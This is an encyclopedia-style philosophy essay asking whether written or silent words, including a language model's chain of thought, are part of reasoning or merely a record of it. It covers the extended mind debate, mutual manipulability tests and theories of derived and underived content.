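# Whether reasoning in words is part of thinking or a record of it

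## The question and the argument behind it

People often reason in words when they write out sums, draft arguments, or talk problems through with a colleague or silently with themselves. In the 2020s, programs that generate text also began to write out steps before giving an answer. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how such words relate to the reasoning. Some think the reasoning happens in the brain or in the program's internal states, and the words only record it or make it easier. Others think the words are, at least sometimes, part of the reasoning.

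A small calculation is enough to raise the question. To multiply 47 by 36, split 36 into 30 and 6, multiply 47 by each, and add the results:

47 × 36 = 1410 + 282 = 1692

Suppose a person multiplies 47 by 36 with a pencil. She writes 1410 for 47 × 30, puts 282 underneath for 47 × 6, and adds them to get 1692. On another day she has no paper, so she uses inner speech, talking silently to herself. She says "forty-seven thirties, fourteen hundred and ten" and holds on to that number while she works out 47 × 6. Finally, someone types the problem into a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model generates the two products and their sum as text, then gives 1692 as its answer.

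The question is whether the words, including numerals and other conventional symbols, are part of the reasoning in each case. The answer may differ across the three cases. The pencil marks are plainly outside the person's head. Her silent words are inside it, but it is unclear what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* leaves open whether inner speech is a form of speech, a form of thought, both or neither. People also dispute whether the language model reasons at all, so a more modest question for the model is whether the text is part of whatever process produces the answer.

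### Record, expression, aid, part

Words can have four roles in reasoning. A *record* preserves a completed step so that someone can check it or return to it. An *expression* makes a thought apparent to other people or to the thinker, as when someone who has worked out the answer says "it's 1692". An *aid* makes the reasoning faster, easier or more reliable without being part of it, as good lighting does. A *constitutive part* is a component of the reasoning itself, as adding 1410 and 282 is a component of this multiplication.

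A single piece of writing can have several of these roles. When someone works out 47 × 36 on paper, the 1410 she writes down records the result of 47 × 30. To a teacher looking over her shoulder, it expresses what she believes that product to be. Because it is on the page, she doesn't have to remember it while she works out 47 × 6. When she adds the two products, she looks at the digits column by column, and what she does next depends on what she sees. If a smudge had turned 1410 into 1470, she would have got 1752 instead of 1692.

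So the numeral affects the answer, but that alone does not make it part of her reasoning. Aids affect answers too, and a faulty calculator would also have misled her. The numeral could be both a record and a part of her reasoning, so the question is whether it is a part or *merely* a record, an expression or an aid.

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, begin with two cases much like the first two here, multiplying 347 by 957 in the head and then on paper. On paper, a person uses vision to keep the tens and hundreds lined up, writes down the digit to carry instead of remembering it, and can see from the written work how far the calculation has got. Adams and Aizawa grant that a person uses different cognitive capacities with a pencil than without one, but they count the pencil and paper as non-cognitive tools. They compare them to lopping shears, because nobody supposes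 that the muscular processes in a gardener's arms continue into the blades.

In *Interview of Richard Feynman* (1973), Charles Weiner looks through the physicist's dated research notebooks and calls them a record of his day-to-day work. Feynman objects that he did the work on the paper. Weiner suggests that the work happened in Feynman's head and that the notebooks are a record of it, but Feynman rejects that too. This is good evidence that the pages were more than a record. It is weaker evidence that they were part of his thinking, since someone might say the same about an aid they couldn't work without.

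### Content, vehicles and cognition

The central argument in the dispute is about meaning, and it uses the terms *content* and *vehicle*. The content of a thought, sentence or other representation is its subject and what it conveys about that subject. A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as ink marks, a brain state or a pattern of activity in a computer. The numerals 1692 and MDCXCII are different vehicles with the same content.

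A *representation* is a vehicle with content, and philosophers usually require more than a correlation between the vehicle and something in the world. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two conditions on which naturalistic theories of internal representations have converged. The vehicle must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information in what it does next. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. A public sentence can have false content too, as "47 × 30 = 1470" does.

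*Cognition* has no agreed definition. Adams and Aizawa work from examples such as learning, remembering, sensing, perceiving and thinking. They do not require a cognitive process to be conscious. They want a *mark of the cognitive*, a condition that separates cognitive processes from all others, but admit that nobody yet has a complete one. Reasoning is a kind of thinking, so if words cannot be parts of cognition, they cannot be parts of reasoning either.

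The debate often draws on the idea of a *language of thought*, a hypothesised mental code in which thinking takes place. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this code would have a syntax and reusable parts, as Spanish or Haitian Creole does, but it would be a formal language distinct from any that people speak. On this account, most of what we call thinking would consist of inferences over sentences in the code. Someone who holds this view would naturally regard the silent "fourteen hundred and ten" as a translation of a thought that already exists in the code, but the hypothesis does not require that conclusion. Many of its defenders allow that the mind also uses representations in other formats, and Adams and Aizawa, who accept the hypothesis, say that their case does not depend on it.

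### How a language model comes to write steps

A language model is a neural network that works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a *forward pass*, which is one run through its layers, the network takes in text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The program selects a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the response is complete. A *chain of thought* is the text of intermediate steps that a model generates in this way before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model given extra training to produce a chain of thought before it answers. Millière and Buckner report that reasoning models consistently do better than ordinary ones on reasoning tasks.

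In the example, "1410" and "282" are already part of the model's input when it generates the final sum. This looks much like the person glancing back at her page, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes the generated text as an external memory from which the model retrieves interim results. Millière and Buckner are more careful about the comparison. When a person writes out a proof line by line, each line is a key part of the input to the next step, but this need not be true of a model. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes, the written steps may be incorrect, and later computation may not use them. The model might have computed 1692 another way and generated the textbook steps anyway.

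The name "chain of thought" does not help answer the question. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical study of the field's vocabulary, notes that Wei and colleagues, who popularised the method, explicitly left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". Yet the title of their paper says that the method elicits reasoning.

### The argument from borrowed meaning

One argument, if it worked, would settle the matter for all words at once. It starts from a difference in how things come by their content. An item has *derived content* if it has that content only because minds, conventions or other contentful states give it that content. The numeral 4 stands for four because people use it that way, and had they settled on another mark, that mark would have done as well. An item has *underived content* if it does not get its content from other contentful states. Many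 philosophers believe that thoughts have content of this second kind, though they disagree about where it comes from. The argument runs:

1. Words have only derived content.
2. Only items with underived content can be parts of cognition.
3. So words are never parts of cognition.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it rules out only one of the four roles. Someone who accepts (3) can still hold that long multiplication is hopeless without written numerals, provided the numerals count as aids.

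The materials come from Adams and Aizawa, who used them against the *extended mind*, the thesis that items outside the body can be constitutive parts of a mind or its processes. Their claim is weaker than (2), however. They say that cognitive states "must involve" underived content, but concede that it is unclear how much of each state has to have it, since a mental code might include something like punctuation marks, which represent nothing. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, a later reply to critics, they explain that the condition excludes a process with no underived content at all.

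The person with the pencil uses her brain, so her calculation as a whole has plenty of underived content. The weaker condition therefore allows the numerals to be parts of a mixed process, and *The holy grail of cognitivism* (Menary 2010) says that this reading leaves no objection to answer. Yet Adams and Aizawa also argue that a forgetful man's notebook entries cannot be his beliefs or memories, partly because the symbols in the notebook have merely derived content. To exclude the symbols because of where their meaning comes from, they need something close to (2). That strong premise is the one that would exclude words from thinking, so it is the one that needs testing.

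One can reply to premise (1) by finding words whose content is not all borrowed. Inner speech is the obvious candidate, and Adams and Aizawa themselves offer some support for it. They say that convention fixes what the written word "dog" means, but that this does not imply that convention fixes what a mental image of the word means. The image might get its content as a thought about a tree or a rock does, by satisfying some natural condition that does not depend on agreement among speakers. For language models, a reply of this type would have to show that the generated words have content for the model itself, beyond what human writers and readers give them.

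Critics of premise (2) grant that words borrow their content but deny that this disqualifies them from being part of thinking. Menary argues that the premise has the absurd implication that silently reasoning in English is not thinking. He cites Jerry Fodor, the best-known proponent of the language of thought, who said he would not be surprised if some arithmetical thinking consisted in running memorised procedures over public number words ("now carry the '2'"). If silent calculation with borrowed symbols is cognitive, Menary sees no good reason to deny that written calculation is too. Menary's *Writing as thinking* states in its abstract that creating and manipulating written sentences is part of our cognitive processing. Defenders of the extended mind reach a similar position by holding that an item's role in the process matters more than how it got its meaning.

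Inner speech challenges a different premise depending on whether its content is derived. If the silent "fourteen hundred and ten" has only derived content and is nevertheless part of thinking, premise (2) is false. If it has underived content and really is a word, premise (1) is false. A defender of the argument can reply that what passes through the person's mind is a representation *of* a word, and no more a word than an image of a stop sign is a stop sign. Adams and Aizawa's remarks about mental images suggest this reply. But the argument then applies only to words out in the world and leaves open whether inner speech is thinking.

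### A text can be a mere record for other reasons

Defeating the argument would remove one general reason for thinking that words are never part of reasoning, but it would not show that any particular words are. Adams and Aizawa make a related point with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Being connected to a thinker does not make a thing part of the thinking, whatever one believes about derived content. For example, if a student solves a problem in rough and then copies out the working neatly, the neat copy is a record, and we can tell this without a theory of meaning.

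The same holds for language models. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its changing internal states and treat the visible text as a "partial interface" to that reasoning. The argument rests on experiments and does not depend on where words get their meaning. In some experiments, the internal states indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the relevant steps. In others, researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, with no chain of thought in the prompt. Wang presents the view as a working hypothesis, partly because many of the studies change the text and the amount of computation together, and accepts that the text is part of the reasoning where a system's design forces the answer to depend on it.

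Other work offers support for both views. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research at New York University in which strings of dots could work effectively in place of a readable chain of thought. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) accepts that a chain of thought can be an after-the-fact rationalisation, but argues against dismissing all written reasoning for that reason, since researchers can test whether the intermediate steps affect the answer and can train models to make sure the steps do.

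For the multiplication, such a test might replace the model's "1410" with "1470" before the model generates the sum. If the answer changed to 1752, the numeral was more than a record. We still wouldn't know whether it was an aid to the thinking or part of it, and the same is true for the person with the smudged page.

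## Being part of a process and merely helping it

The smudged 1410 led a person to the wrong answer, so her calculation depended on that numeral. Whether the numeral was also part of the calculation depends on how parts differ from causes. On the standard view, which Baumgartner and Wilutzky set out in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, a cause is separate from its effect and comes before it, whereas the constitutive parts of a process overlap with it in space and time. For example, a teacher who sets the problem causes the calculation but isn't part of it.

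One part of a process can cause another part. If a person works out 47 × 30 in her head and then uses the result, the first step belongs to the calculation and also affects the later ones. If she writes down 1410, the numeral could also be part of the calculation, or it could be something she looks at while the calculation takes place entirely in her brain. On either view, the numeral affects what she does next.

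### The parity principle

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a cognitive process can extend beyond the body. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine rotating a shape or press a button that rotates it on the screen. They cite estimates by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to position one they already know will fit.

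Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think rotation by the implant would be as cognitive as ordinary mental rotation. The button and the computer do the same computational work as the implant and differ only in being outside the head. Since the dispute is about whether that difference matters, nobody can simply assume that it does. Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from this, which philosophers call the *parity principle*. It says that something in the world is part of a cognitive process if we would readily call it part of one were the same thing to happen in the head.

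"The Extended Mind" includes long multiplication with pen and paper among its examples, and also mentions a philosopher who thinks best by writing. Its principle is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would count it as part of her thinking were it inside the head. Suppose someone with an unusually good visual memory is multiplying 47 by 36. She pictures 1410, the product of 47 and 30, in a column, and it stays there until she looks at it again to add. Most people would call the pictured numeral part of her calculation. If so, a numeral written in pencil and used the same way seems to have an equal claim to be part of the calculation.

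In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa accept the parity principle as Clark and Chalmers word it. They take it to mean only that being outside the head does not disqualify a process from being cognitive. They suggest that artificial cells in the retina that respond to light just as natural ones do might count as cognitive, if perception is cognitive and begins at the retina. But they don't think pencil and paper do anything that we would call cognitive if it happened in the head. So the parity principle doesn't settle the case of the written sum, because it leaves open how closely an outside process has to resemble an inner one, and in what respects.

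### Otto's notebook

The best-known example in *The extended mind* is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. This is a *standing* belief, one that a person has without thinking about it at the time. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes new information in it and looks things up when he needs them. He too hears about the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

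Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook entry does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so even before he looked, he also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street. One could say instead that Otto only believed that the address was in the notebook. They reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation, since nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but whose notebook gives 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he and Otto have different beliefs. They argue that people should use the word "believe" in this wider way because it would be more useful in explaining what people do, and they don't rest the case on how people ordinarily use the word.

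They do not think that every written note is a belief. Otto's notebook has four features that make the case a clear one:

- **Constant availability:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when the information in it would be relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads there without question.
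- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are confident that the first three matter. They are less sure of the fourth, because a person might acquire an ordinary belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, shows why the fourth condition is hard to give up. Otto can easily phone directory assistance, he does so whenever he needs a number, and he trusts what the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already has a belief about the phone number of every person listed, which is absurd. The fourth condition, that he consciously endorsed the information in the past, avoids this result because Otto has never considered most of those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside Otto, and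 if a notebook entry needs it before it can count as a belief, the notebook starts to look like a tool he uses.

All of this is about standing belief, which Otto is supposed to have even while the notebook is shut in his pocket. Multiplying on paper, by contrast, is a process that is over in a minute. As Clark and Chalmers point out, someone could accept that cognitive processing extends outside the head and still hold that all beliefs are states of the brain.

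The notebook conditions are also a poor test for a sheet of scrap paper. The person may never have used the sheet before and may throw it away afterwards, and if she is careful she will check the 1410 before adding it. The numeral could fail Otto's conditions in these ways and still be part of her calculation, just as an idea that she has only once and double-checks can be part of her reasoning. Someone can also agree that Otto's entry is a belief without agreeing that writing is thinking.

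### The coupling-constitution fallacy

Adams and Aizawa think that most arguments for the extended mind contain the same mistake, which they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. In its simple form the reasoning goes:

1. What happens in a tool is causally connected, or *coupled*, to a person's cognitive process.
2. So what happens in the tool is part of that cognitive process.

Adams and Aizawa offer several counterexamples to the step from influencing a process to being part of it. Nerve cells make a muscle contract by releasing chemicals where nerve and muscle meet, yet the release is not part of the contraction. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, and the bending affects the air conditioner that cools the room. The influence runs both ways, but the bending doesn't spread from the strip into the room. A spinning bowling ball knocks down pins because of how it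 grips the alley, but nobody says that the spinning extends into the alley.

A longer version of the argument has an extra step:

1. A person and a tool are coupled.
2. So together they form a cognitive system.
3. So cognition takes place in the tool as well as in the person.

Adams and Aizawa grant (2) for the sake of argument but deny that (3) follows. In an air-conditioning system, for example, the air cools as it passes over the evaporation coil. The thermostat is also part of the system, but the electrical activity inside it is not air-conditioning.

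Critics who accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing helping a process with being part of it admit that they are reconstructing the argument, and that the people they accuse usually deny reasoning this way. Clark and Chalmers do write that a person and an external object can form a "coupled system", and that removing the object makes the person less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. If that were their whole argument, the charge would be fair, because removing oxygen would have the same effect. But their parity principle also requires the outside process to do something that would count as cognitive if it happened in the head. This adds a premise about what the tool does, but doesn't tell us how to judge whether the premise is true.

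Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies to the joke about the thinking pencil with a parody in which a V4 neuron, a cell in a visual area of the brain, thinks that there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to a monkey. It is silly to suppose that a single neuron thinks, but it can still be part of what the monkey sees with. Clark says that coupling was meant to explain when an object becomes part of a larger cognitive system, not to make the object cognitive on its own. The conditions on Otto's notebook were meant to specify what sort of coupling is enough. For Clark, an entry counts as a standing belief because it is ready to guide Otto's behaviour as such beliefs normally do.

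This is a good answer to the joke, but it doesn't deal with the air conditioner. A computer's fan is part of the computer. It speeds up when the processor works harder, and the machine would overheat without it, but the fan does no computing. Someone who thinks the pencilled 1410 is part of the person's thinking needs to explain why it is more like the computer's memory than its fan. One plausible explanation is that the next step uses the number the numeral stands for, whereas the fan only keeps the machine running. But that is a claim about the numeral's role in the calculation, and coupling alone doesn't establish it.

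### Using the environment without extending into it

Rupert's alternative is that cognition is *embedded*, meaning that it takes place inside the person but depends very heavily, often in unexpected ways, on things outside the body. His example is a man who wants to speak to a friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room to find her, because he can look around for something that moves. The layout of the room saves him mental work without being part of his mind.

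Rupert also objects to the argument that the surroundings must be part of thinking because we can't understand thinking without them. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy is not part of the invasion.

The embedded and extended views often predict the same behaviour. Both imply that people will do long multiplication faster and more accurately with a pencil. When the two views explain the facts equally well, Rupert prefers the embedded view because psychologists would have to revise less of what they already believe.

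He also argues that the extended view sometimes explains less. His main example is memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples so that they can give the wife's name when they hear the husband's. The experimenter then tells them that the couples have all divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first list because the old pairs get in the way, which psychologists call *negative transfer*. If they instead wrote both lists down and consulted the second one during the test, the first list wouldn't interfere, because the new names would be as easy to copy down as the old ones.

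Another example is the *generation effect*. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave some people sentences linking pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and had others make up their own. The people who had made up their own sentences were significantly better at supplying "ball" when they later heard "cow". It shouldn't matter who made up the sentence if people can look up the word in an open notebook. Rupert didn't test people with notebooks, but his predictions are hard to doubt. He concludes that notes and memories are different kinds of thing, since they differ in the respects that psychologists of memory study.

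A defender of the extended mind can accept all of this but deny that it matters. On this view, parity concerns a state's coarse functional role, which is what it does in rough, everyday terms, such as keeping information and making it available to guide action. Critics such as Rupert instead identify cognitive processes by the finer details that scientists investigate, and Baumgartner and Wilutzky trace the stalemate in the debate partly to this difference. Clark and Chalmers support the coarse view with the case of Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She retrieves information less efficiently, but she clearly still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Similarly, someone who learned the remarried couples without any interference from the old pairs would have an unusual memory, but it would still be a memory, so in both cases at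 least some of the fine details can't be essential.

Rupert replies that a category broad enough to include both notebooks and memories explains very little. If Otto and a person with a good memory take the test on the couples, they will perform differently, and to explain the difference we have to say which of them used a notebook. He adds that human memory systems have more in common with one another than with a notebook. For instance, much of the data on learning and forgetting fits the same type of mathematical curve. The defender therefore needs a description loose enough to include Lucy but strict enough to exclude the telephone directory, and the two sides have not agreed on one.

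This evidence has less force against the written sum. Rupert compares two ways of storing information, but a single process can have very different parts. Recalling that 7 × 6 is 42 is very different from carrying a digit, but both are parts of the multiplication. So the pencilled 1410 could be part of it too, even though it doesn't fade or get mixed up as a remembered number might. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) describes a "second wave" of arguments that rely on how closely brains and their surroundings are integrated when people solve certain tasks. These arguments don't depend on similarity to memory, but anyone who makes them must still explain why close integration makes two interacting things one cognitive process, so Adams and Aizawa's objection applies again.

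### Testing the written line

Some philosophers have tried to get past the stalemate with a test that doesn't require a definition of cognition. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed that a component is a constitutive part of a process if it lies within the process in space and time and if experimentally changing either one changes the other. The second condition is called *mutual manipulability*. Krickel explains in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that it excludes gravity as a part of performing a memory task, because changing gravity would affect how well people did, but changing the task would not affect gravity.

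The simplest intervention in the paper calculation is to take the paper away, but this is a crude test. If the person can no longer get the answer, she depended on the paper, but she would also fail without light, which only helps her calculate. If she finishes the sum in her head, the paper may still have been part of the process while she was using it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) discuss a similar problem with kidneys in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. Removing one kidney may not affect the regulation of the blood, because the other compensates, even though both were regulating it before.

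The smudge changed a digit, which added 60 to the numeral and exactly 60 to her answer. Dimming the light might slow her down or cause a random mistake, but it wouldn't reliably add 60. This shows that she is using the number written on the page. Her calculation also affects the numeral, since she writes 1440 instead of 1410 if the problem is 48 × 36, while the light stays as it was. Does this prove that the numeral is part of her thinking?

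Passing Craver's test doesn't show that something is part of thinking, because bodily movements can pass it too. Krickel considers an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. Their arm movements changed with the pattern, and holding their arms still would have disrupted the copying. By Craver's test the arm movements are part of the copying, but even supporters of the extended mind don't count them as thinking. The movements of the hand that writes 1410 would also pass. Krickel proposes a further condition, that the cognitive parts of a task are those not specific to one behaviour, and suggests that some things outside the brain may meet it.

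Another problem is that the test requires a part to lie within the process, so we must already know whether the calculation includes the page before we can apply it. Dropping the requirement would repeat the coupling-constitution fallacy, since tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. Krickel thinks it fair to assume that the calculation includes the page, because being located within a process isn't enough to make something a constitutive part. Baumgartner and Wilutzky object that this assumes an answer to one of the questions in dispute.

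The third intervention is to let someone else write the line. Suppose she works out 47 × 30 and dictates the result, 1410, to a friend. Nothing important seems to have changed. Now suppose the friend works out 47 × 30 and writes the result without telling her how he got it. The numeral affects her addition in exactly the same way, but she never did the multiplication. If past endorsement were necessary, the friend's numeral would be excluded, because she hadn't accepted the number before she read it. Yet people often use results they never worked out, such as a product learned from a multiplication table, and recalling one of those looks like part of calculating. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why another person's mental states couldn't be part of one's own mind, given enough trust, reliance and access. So a numeral can contribute to someone's answer without recording her reasoning.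 Interventions on the addition can't reveal whether it does record her reasoning, because that depends on how the numeral got there.

The tests are better at ruling parts out than at confirming them. Changing a digit in a neat copy can't affect an answer she has already reached, so the copy was not part of reaching it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue that no experiment can show that something is a constitutive part of a cognitive process, only that it isn't. They think the case for calling something a part has to rest on considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power.

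In 2021, Craver and his colleagues published a newer version of his test, in which researchers block a component, stimulate it, and check that it is active when the whole process runs normally. The numeral would probably pass. Covering it up disrupts the calculation, supplying it helps her reach the answer, and it appears on the page whenever she multiplies 47 by 36 in her usual way. But Baumgartner and Casini argue that these experiments only find causal steps between an input and an output. Here the experiments would show that the numeral is a step between the problem and the answer, which was not in dispute.

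Not everyone accepts that causes and parts are so distinct. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends the idea that when two things continuously affect each other, this causal relation can make one a constitutive part of the other's activity. That might apply to someone who writes, looks, crosses out and writes again. It applies less well when she writes 1410 once and glances at it once. A defender of the idea would also have to explain why it doesn't apply to the thermostat and the room, which also continuously affect each other.

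The page is also, in one sense, part of what she does, since she needs it to multiply on paper. It is harder to say which parts of that activity are thinking, and showing that one part depends on another doesn't settle the question. Adams and Aizawa therefore say that we have to look at the nature of the process itself, and they want a mark of the cognitive. They suggest that cognitive processes follow distinctive principles, such as the laws of human memory, and that they involve underived content, which doesn't borrow its meaning from something else. Rupert's evidence about notebooks supports the first suggestion, and the argument from borrowed meaning comes from the second.

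## Derived and underived content

The case against words being part of thinking depends on the claim that their meaning is borrowed. Philosophers usually discuss borrowed meaning in terms of *intentionality*, which means aboutness and has no special connection with intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* (1987) that a belief can be about icebergs and a book can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything.

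In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle compares three remarks about thirst. A person who says she is thirsty reports a state she is really in, which involves a desire to drink. Someone who says his lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively, because the lawn only needs water. Someone who says that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" is speaking literally, but the sentence has that meaning only because French speakers use it to express their thirst. Searle says that the person has *intrinsic* intentionality, the lawn *as-if* intentionality and the sentence *derived* intentionality.

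Derived intentionality is real, unlike as-if intentionality, which isn't a kind of intentionality. The French sentence does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, even though that meaning is derived.

By "intrinsic" intentionality, Searle means intentionality that a thing really has, rather than intentionality ascribed to it as a figure of speech or derived from somebody else's use of it. The word can mislead, because it often describes what a thing has regardless of its relations to other things, as the moon has its mass. In Searle's sense, a thought could have intrinsic intentionality even if its content depended on how the thinker was related to the world.

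John Haugeland calls underived content *original* intentionality, a term that emphasises where the content comes from. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their own use. Loading it into a computer that answers typed questions doesn't change this. In another example, Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of familiar symbols, such as "=5=1÷", which can be decoded as 1 + 1 = 2 or as 9 ÷ 9 = 8. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the machine's fifteen symbols among themselves, and the marks alone give no reason to prefer any of them. But Haugeland thinks we would have good reason to prefer a scheme that turned everything the machine printed into true equations, since that could hardly be a coincidence.

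### Why some content seems to be underived

The numeral 1410 stands for a number because people take it to stand for that number, and taking it that way is itself a contentful state. Suppose that this state also had its content only because some further state interpreted it. The further state would then need an interpreter, and so would that interpreter. The argument from this regress runs:

1. Some things have content.
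2. Whatever has derived content gets it from something else that has content.
3. The borrowing can't go back for ever or in a circle.
4. So something has underived content.

The weakest step is (3), because public language and thought might have developed together, each giving the other its content. But then language and thought as a whole would have content that they didn't get from anything outside them, which is close to what the argument was meant to prove.

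The regress argument doesn't establish which things have underived content. Searle's answer is that the meaning of language rests on the biologically more basic intentionality of the mind or brain, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*. The argument also doesn't explain how anything could have content without an interpreter, which several philosophers have tried to explain with mixed success.

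### Content without an interpreter

An explanation of underived content would be circular if it relied on meaning or belief. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes the usual aim as specifying, without such notions, a relation between a mental state and what it is about. The relation might be causal, for instance, or based on evolutionary function.

If a thought is about whatever causes it, it is hard to explain how a thought can be mistaken. Suppose a cow on a dark night makes someone think "horse". Since cows in the dark are among the causes of that thought, they are also part of what it is about. The thought then means "horse or cow in the dark", so it is true. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or".

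Fred Dretske's theory begins with information. When a doorbell is working properly, its ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes the doorbell ring, the ringing doesn't carry that information, so information in this sense is never false. To explain how a representation can be wrong, Dretske adds the idea of function. A state represents what it has the job of indicating, and it can fail at that job. People gave the doorbell its job, so its content is derived. But Dretske thinks learning can give a brain state a job without anyone intending it.

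Suppose a bird gets sick from eating monarch butterflies. A brain state that monarchs trigger then acquires the role of stopping the bird from eating, because that state indicated monarchs. If a harmless lookalike later triggers the same state, the bird has misrepresented the lookalike as a monarch.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) endorses Jerry Fodor's objection that Dretske's theory depends on when learning ends, which nothing in nature marks. A lookalike that triggered the state while the bird was still learning would help determine what the state indicated, but one that triggered it afterwards would produce an error. The theory also leaves no room for innate concepts, though Dretske accepted this because he doubted that there were any.

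Fodor's own theory is about which causal links depend on which. Horses cause "horse" thoughts, and so do some cows in bad light. If horses didn't cause these thoughts, cows wouldn't either, because a cow causes them only when it is mistaken for a horse. But horses would still cause "horse" thoughts even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. This *asymmetric dependence* is supposed to explain why the thought is only about horses. An error is a thought caused through the dependent link. Fodor meant the theory to apply only to mental representations, and was prepared to accept that English words represent things only because we intend to communicate our thoughts with them.

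Fodor's theory doesn't need a training period or any facts about purpose. Dennett objects that it doesn't establish what the basic link is. The thought might be about horses, or about horses and any other four-legged animals that look like them. Dennett thinks Fodor could rule out the second possibility only by trusting introspection or by considering what the thought is for, and Fodor wanted to avoid theories based on purpose.

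Ruth Millikan argues that a signal's content depends on what natural selection has preserved the signal for, and especially on how its users respond to it. A honeybee returning from a patch of flowers performs a dance, and other bees fly off in the direction that corresponds to it. The mechanisms for dancing and for following dances have survived because dances led bees to nectar often enough. So a dance represents nectar in a certain place, and it is false if there is no nectar there.

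On this view, a signal can often be wrong, as long as the occasions when it was right explain why it survived. Dennett gives an example that fits this view. Many animals have brain circuits that respond to patterns with vertical symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, in the wild, such a pattern usually means another animal is facing them. The circuit indicates only symmetry, but given its purpose, it represents something like "someone is looking at you". A quick warning about predators is useful enough to outweigh the false alarms.

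The bee's dance is also a public signal, but if Millikan is right, its content is underived, because no bee had to understand the dance or agree on what it would mean. Content is therefore not derived just because its vehicle is public. On the usual view, though, the content of English words does depend on what people think and intend.

These theories work best for thoughts about things like butterflies, horses and nectar. Menary argues that none of them explains how someone can think of π as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. The thought that 47 × 30 is 1410 is similarly hard to explain. Numbers don't cause anything, so a theory based on causes has to explain arithmetic indirectly, perhaps through the things people count or, as Menary prefers, through public symbols. The regress is a reason to think that some content is underived, but it would be premature to assume that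 all the content of human thought is underived.

### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett denies that human minds have a special kind of content that artefacts lack. His main example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state that Dennett labels Q, which we might take to mean "this is a US quarter". If a metal slug puts the machine into Q, the machine has made a mistake.

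Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were struck from the same stock as US quarters, and an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish them. The quarter-balboa is now the right coin and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett thinks that whether state Q has changed its meaning by the time the first balboa goes in depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise-holder chose it because it could detect balboas, it correctly accepts its first balboa. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although the owners may soon find a use for the machine. Once we know how people chose and used the machine, there is no deeper fact about what Q means.

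Most philosophers would agree about the machine, but Dennett says the same about people. In one example, Jones, who knows about horses, is taken to a planet with schmorses, animals that look just like horses but aren't. He sees one and has the thought he would normally have on seeing a horse. A *realist* about content thinks there is a fact about whether Jones wrongly believes that he sees a horse or rightly believes that he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about the newly arrived vending machine.

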